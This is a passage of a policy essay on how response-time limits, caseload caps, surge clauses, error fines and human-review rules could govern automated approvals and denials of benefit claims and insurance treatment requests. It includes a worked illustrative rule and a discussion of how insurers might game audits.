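California and Medicare's WISeR pilot already let software approve requests but not deny them. To protect people, such a rule has to count stopping, reducing or suspending a benefit as a denial. California's unemployment agency stopped payment on 1.1 million claims that a fraud-detection tool had flagged, and more than half turned out to be legitimate, according to Ho and colleagues. The software had not formally denied those claims, but the claimants still went without money.

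Fraud is the strongest argument against automatic approval. GAO estimated that states paid $100 billion to $135 billion in fraudulent unemployment benefits during the pandemic, or 11 to 15% of the total. Overwhelmed staff approved many of those claims, so the figure is not an error rate for software, but it shows how much a fast approval system can lose. Wrong approvals can also hurt honest claimants who later have to repay the money.

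An office can limit the losses by capping the value of automatic approvals and checking a random sample. Martin and colleagues call this keeping a human "alongside the loop". They argue that it also helps staff keep the expertise to do the task themselves, which the office would need if it had to switch the software off.

### Caseload caps and time logs

A rule can cap how many cases managers assign to each adjudicator a day. If an adjudicator has 420 minutes a day for reviews and each review takes 15 minutes, the cap would be 28 cases. Social Security's agreement with its judges on scheduling complex cases is a limited version of this.

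Alternatively, the office can log how long each reviewer has a file open. Such a log would have exposed Cigna's 1.2-second denials. But it prevents nominal review only if somebody checks it, and a reviewer can have a file open without reading it. A strict minimum review period would also waste time on requests that an experienced reviewer can properly judge in three minutes.

Caps are therefore the better protection, and logs are more useful for choosing whose work to audit. A cap is harder to sustain because an office with a growing caseload has to hire, automate more approvals or let cases wait. The rule has to allow for at least one of these, or managers will have good reason to ignore the cap.

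### Extra time for a surge

A surge clause gives an office more time to respond when its caseload suddenly rises. Hiring alone can't solve this problem, as the pandemic showed. Minnesota's unemployment agency had 1,500 employees and would have needed about 4,000 under the federal funding model, according to Ho and colleagues. Official training takes six to eight weeks, and experienced staff have to provide it. After California hired extra people early in the pandemic, some tasks took two to five times as long.

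Quality fell along with speed. More than 80% of unemployment decisions passed federal quality checks before the pandemic, but fewer than 60% did in the first period after it began. Many of the staff and some of the benefits were new, so haste was only one possible cause.

An office with too few staff could declare a permanent emergency. The rule can prevent this by defining a surge by the number of new cases rather than by the backlog, which an office can create by cutting staff. The extension should also expire and require the office to add trained staff. *Results Show Leadership Prioritization and Sufficient Resources Among Factors Contributing to High Timeliness*, a release from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, supports the staffing requirement. It links high compliance with a 60-day limit on discrimination decisions partly to sufficient resources.

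A regulator can impose a staffing condition on an insurer, but a public agency can't promise money the legislature hasn't approved, so a statute that sets such a condition for an agency would also need to fund it. Federal funding for unemployment offices falls when claims fall, so the offices had little spare capacity just before the pandemic. The court order on Medicare appeals came closest to linking deadlines to funding, since it let HHS ask for relief if Congress cut its funding.

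### Penalties for mistakes

If the law punishes lateness and ignores errors, an office has a reason to rush. Suppose it pays a fine L for each late decision and E for each wrong one, and rushing a case raises the chance of a mistake by r. Rushing saves L and costs rE on average, so it doesn't pay as long as

E ≥ L / r

If rushing makes a wrong decision ten percentage points more likely and the fine for a late decision is $100, the fine for a wrong decision should be at least $1,000, because rushing would be cheaper than deciding late if the two fines were equal.

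The regulator also has to apply the fine to the estimated number of errors among all decisions. If it audits 400 of 37,200 decisions and fines only the mistakes it finds, the office pays an average of about $11 per mistake, because auditors see only one decision in 93.

Unemployment insurance already has accuracy audits. The Labor Department scores 60 to 100 decisions per state each quarter and expects 75% of them to pass. States met that level only 52% of the time from 2010 to 2019. A state that misses a speed or quality target usually has to file a corrective action plan. States filed 874 of these plans in 2022, some only a few sentences long. The audit samples are also so small that, even with 100 decisions, a state whose true pass rate is 75% could easily score anywhere from 67% to 83% in a quarter.

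The imbalance is worse in food assistance. States can lose money for paying the wrong amount, but Ho and colleagues note that states face no penalty for improper denials, which made up nearly half of all denials in 2023. Some of those were procedural failures and may not have turned away anyone who was eligible.

Audits cost money. The main objection to large fines is that a public agency would pay them out of its budget for adjudicators, so replacing senior managers or bringing in outside reviewers may work better at public agencies.

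### Merit staffing

Some American benefit programmes reserve certain decisions for state civil servants hired on merit and protected from political pressure. This arrangement began partly as a way to reduce delays. The Social Security Act of 1935 left hiring to the states, and there were soon reports that payments were arriving weeks late and jobs were going to political allies. In 1939 President Roosevelt complained to Congress of "incompetent and politically dominated personnel", and Congress required merit standards that year.

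For unemployment insurance, Labor Department guidance from January 2021 allows only staff to analyze facts to determine eligibility, make the determination and advise claimants about eligibility. It also forbids automated findings of fraud or overpayment. In food assistance, with a few exceptions, only merit staff may interview applicants or certify them as eligible. A report for the Agriculture Department interpreted this as requiring a civil servant to make the final decision in every case, although the regulation doesn't use those words.

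Ho and colleagues support the purpose of these rules but think they now block useful tools. Read literally, the 2021 guidance would rule out a chatbot that advises claimants on eligibility, and perhaps software that helps an adjudicator analyse a case. Yet a 2012 Labor Department handbook allows automatic decisions on some issues when the facts "lead to only one conclusion". Ho and colleagues argue that the pandemic forced states to choose between breaking the timeliness standards and risking a breach of the staffing rules, and that many chose to experiment with AI.

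That is some evidence that time pressure leads to automation, though many of the tools detected fraud or answered questions rather than deciding claims.

They also argue that a human signature at the end gives claimants little protection, because it encourages cursory review and automation bias and takes pressure off the agency to find out how its software works. They want civil servants to help design and test the software, monitor its errors, and decide complex cases and appeals. The evidence on nominal review supports their criticism of the final signature.

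Their legal solution is less convincing. They would treat the facts as leading to "only one conclusion" wherever testing shows that people make fewer mistakes with AI than without it, for example an error rate of 15% instead of 25%. But the handbook's phrase refers to the facts of a particular claim. A tool can be better on average and still be wrong about a claim on which reasonable adjudicators would disagree. It would be more honest to change the rule itself and specify the testing that automation requires.

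### Human involvement under European and UK law

The European Union's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, restricts decisions that software makes alone if they significantly affect someone. In August 2026 the Dutch regulator fined Uber €824.99 million under this rule, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) reports that between 2018 and 2022 Uber's systems suspended drivers over suspected fraud or low ratings without adequate human review. *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Uber has appealed. It also describes the decisions as having no human review at all, so the case is a poor guide to how a regulator would treat a reviewer who signs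 off quickly.

The EU's AI Act will add duties for "high-risk" systems, which include software public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits. Out-Law's *Rules on ‘high-risk’ AI to be delayed under EU ‘omnibus’ deal* lists human oversight among those duties, but they do not apply yet. An amendment postponing them took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products.

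The UK used to ban fully automated decisions, with narrow exceptions, but since 5 February 2026 it has generally allowed them with safeguards, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. People must be able to contest such a decision and get a human to intervene. The older restriction still applies to decisions that rely even partly on sensitive data, according to Freshfields' *UK data reforms unpacked*. Sensitive data includes health information, so the restriction should still cover most decisions about disability benefits or medical treatment.

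The UK rules apply only where there is no "meaningful human involvement", the term used in *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, guidance from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator. Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect* explains that the rules do not apply if a person reviews the decision and is free to change it, but that rubber-stamping does not count. An organisation can therefore avoid the safeguards by claiming that its staff review each decision. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* reports that the regulator found many employers describing their recruitment software as support for human decisions when there was often no meaningful human involvement.

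The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) consulted on new guidance from March to May 2026, and its *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described the guidance as "forthcoming" on 13 November. The ICO was also collecting evidence until 20 November for a statutory code on AI and automated decisions (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*). A response-time rule could make the test of meaningful involvement more concrete by reserving a set amount of time for each review.

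### An illustrative rule

Suppose a regulator wants to set limits for an insurer that receives 600 non-urgent treatment requests a day. Urgent requests would have their own, shorter limit and separate staff. The rule might look like this:

1. The insurer has five working days to decide a standard request and 15 to decide a complex one. A request is complex if it covers more than one treatment or has a file of over 500 pages.
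2. It must meet those limits for 90% of requests in each group and decide every request within twice the limit. After that, an independent reviewer decides at the insurer's expense.
3. It may pause the clock once, for up to ten working days, to ask for a named document that it cannot obtain itself.
4. Software may approve requests. Only a clinician may refuse, reduce or end treatment, and must record a provisional decision before seeing any recommendation from software.
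5. Managers must allow an average of 15 minutes for a standard review and 40 for a complex one, and may assign each clinician no more than 420 minutes of reviews a day.
6. If new requests stay at least 25% above the average of the past three years for ten working days, the limits double for up to 60 working days. Within ten more working days, the insurer must add enough trained clinicians to do half of the extra work.
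7. Each quarter, independent clinicians re-decide 400 randomly chosen requests without seeing the original outcome. The target error rate is 5%, and fines begin above 7%.
8. The insurer pays $100 for each late decision beyond the permitted 10%, and $1,000 for each estimated wrong decision above the 5% target once fines begin.

### Testing the numbers

Suppose software approves 30% of the 600 requests. Of the other 420, 340 are standard and 80 are complex. The review time needed each day is

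340 × 15 + 80 × 40 = 8,300 minutes

Twenty clinicians have 8,400 minutes a day, so the insurer can comply, but only just. If requests rose to 900 a day for ten days, with the same mix, the unfinished work would reach 40,500 minutes. The clinicians could still decide the oldest requests within five days, but at normal volumes they would have only 100 spare minutes a day and would need 405 working days to catch up. Twenty-two clinicians would need about 34 working days. Much of the protection therefore comes from employing 10% more people than the average day requires.

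The staffing condition would limit the queue in a longer surge. If 22 clinicians received 900 requests a day for 30 days, the queue would grow to 10.4 days' work, too long to meet even the doubled limit on standard requests. Adding five clinicians after day 20 would keep it to about 6.6 days. The insurer could not train five newcomers that quickly, so it would have to keep former reviewers or staff from other departments ready to help.

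The insurer should also plan for its approval software to fail. If the 180 automatic approvals were all standard requests, clinicians would spend another 2,700 minutes a day reviewing them, and the insurer would need 27 clinicians in total.

The audit is less precise than it might seem. If auditors find 20 errors in 400 decisions, the error rate is 5%, with a 95% margin of

1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95 / 400) ≈ 0.021

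or about two percentage points either way. This is why fines begin above 7%. An insurer with a true error rate of 5% would exceed that level by bad luck only about 3% of the time, while one with a rate of 10% would exceed it about 97% of the time. But an insurer could let its error rate drift from 5% to nearly 7%, adding more than 700 wrong decisions a quarter, and often pay nothing. Basing the fines on a full year of audits would help, because 1,600 decisions reduce the margin to about one point.

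Auditors also make mistakes. If they were wrong 5% of the time, an audit of perfect decisions would show a 5% error rate. A second auditor should therefore confirm each disagreement before it counts. At 30 minutes per request, the first round of auditing would take 200 hours a quarter, or slightly less than half of one clinician's time.

### How the insurer could still game it

The weakest point is the overall error rate. Suppose the insurer denies 20% of requests, and 17% of those denials are wrong, compared with 2% of its approvals. Its overall error rate is then

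0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 17% = 5%

It would meet the target even though about one in six of the patients it refused should have been approved. The regulator should therefore audit a separate sample of 400 denials and set an error limit for denials alone.

The insurer could also ask doctors for more records until a file passed 500 pages, which would triple the time limit. The rule would prevent this if it counted only the pages in the original request. The insurer could dismiss requests over small errors, so the audit should count dismissals as denials. Or it could tell its clinicians to always enter "deny" as their provisional decision and then copy the software's answer. If a clinician's provisional decisions are nearly all the same, auditors should look more closely at that clinician's files.

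Managers might also obey the limit of 420 assigned minutes but pay bonuses for finishing early. The regulator could ban such bonuses, but pressure from a manager's remarks or a ranking of staff by speed would be harder to detect. The time logs may help, since a clinician with 28 standard reviews who regularly finishes by lunchtime is probably not spending 15 minutes on each.

### The case for strict deadlines

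Every exception to the rule allows a longer wait, and the people waiting may be unable to pay rent or get treatment. Early in the pandemic, about 250,000 people, or a tenth of initial unemployment applicants, waited more than 70 days for their first payment. Offices can also exploit exceptions more easily than claimants can, because they know the rules and control the records.

A fixed limit is easier to enforce, too. Advocates have sued several states for breaking food-assistance rules, and in Missouri a federal judge ordered the agency to propose a compliance plan and report every month. *Deadlines in Administrative Law* recognises that a deadline can force a reluctant agency to act, but warns that it can also lower the quality of decisions and lead agencies to use worse procedures.

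As in the Vermont case, these are good reasons to limit idle time and keep a final deadline for every case, but weaker reasons to shorten the review itself. Under the illustrative rule, a standard request can wait five working days for a 15-minute review. Cutting the review to five minutes would hardly shorten a patient's wait unless the office had a queue, and then adding staff would shorten it with less risk of error.

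### The case for letting AI decide more

Human reviewers often make bad decisions, and reserving denials for them may preserve mistakes that good software would avoid. Ho and colleagues describe improper food-assistance denials and failed quality checks, which set a low standard for software to beat. Automatic decisions could also cut waits from months to days. If software wrongly refuses fewer people than clinicians do, requiring a clinician's signature makes patients wait longer for a worse decision.

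This argument is strong where the software has passed a fair test. The test should compare the software with adjudicators who have enough time, because a comparison with overworked staff would reward the insurer for understaffing. It should also measure wrongful denials separately, because software can repeat one mistake across thousands of similar claims, as Michigan's fraud system did. Later analysis found that 93% of that system's fraud findings were wrong, and most of those cases had received no human review.

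A convincing test needs more than 400 cases. If software and clinicians are each wrong about 5% of the time, comparing 400 decisions from each leaves a margin of about three percentage points, so the test could miss a noticeable difference in the software's favor or against it. Reducing the margin to one point takes about 3,650 decisions from each. At 30 minutes per decision, auditing all 7,300 would take 3,650 hours, or about two people's work for a year. An insurer that handles 150,000 requests a year could staff that audit. If its software passed, a regulator could reasonably let the software issue some denials on its own, starting with narrow categories where patients can easily get a human review, and require a new test whenever the software or the coverage rules changed substantially.
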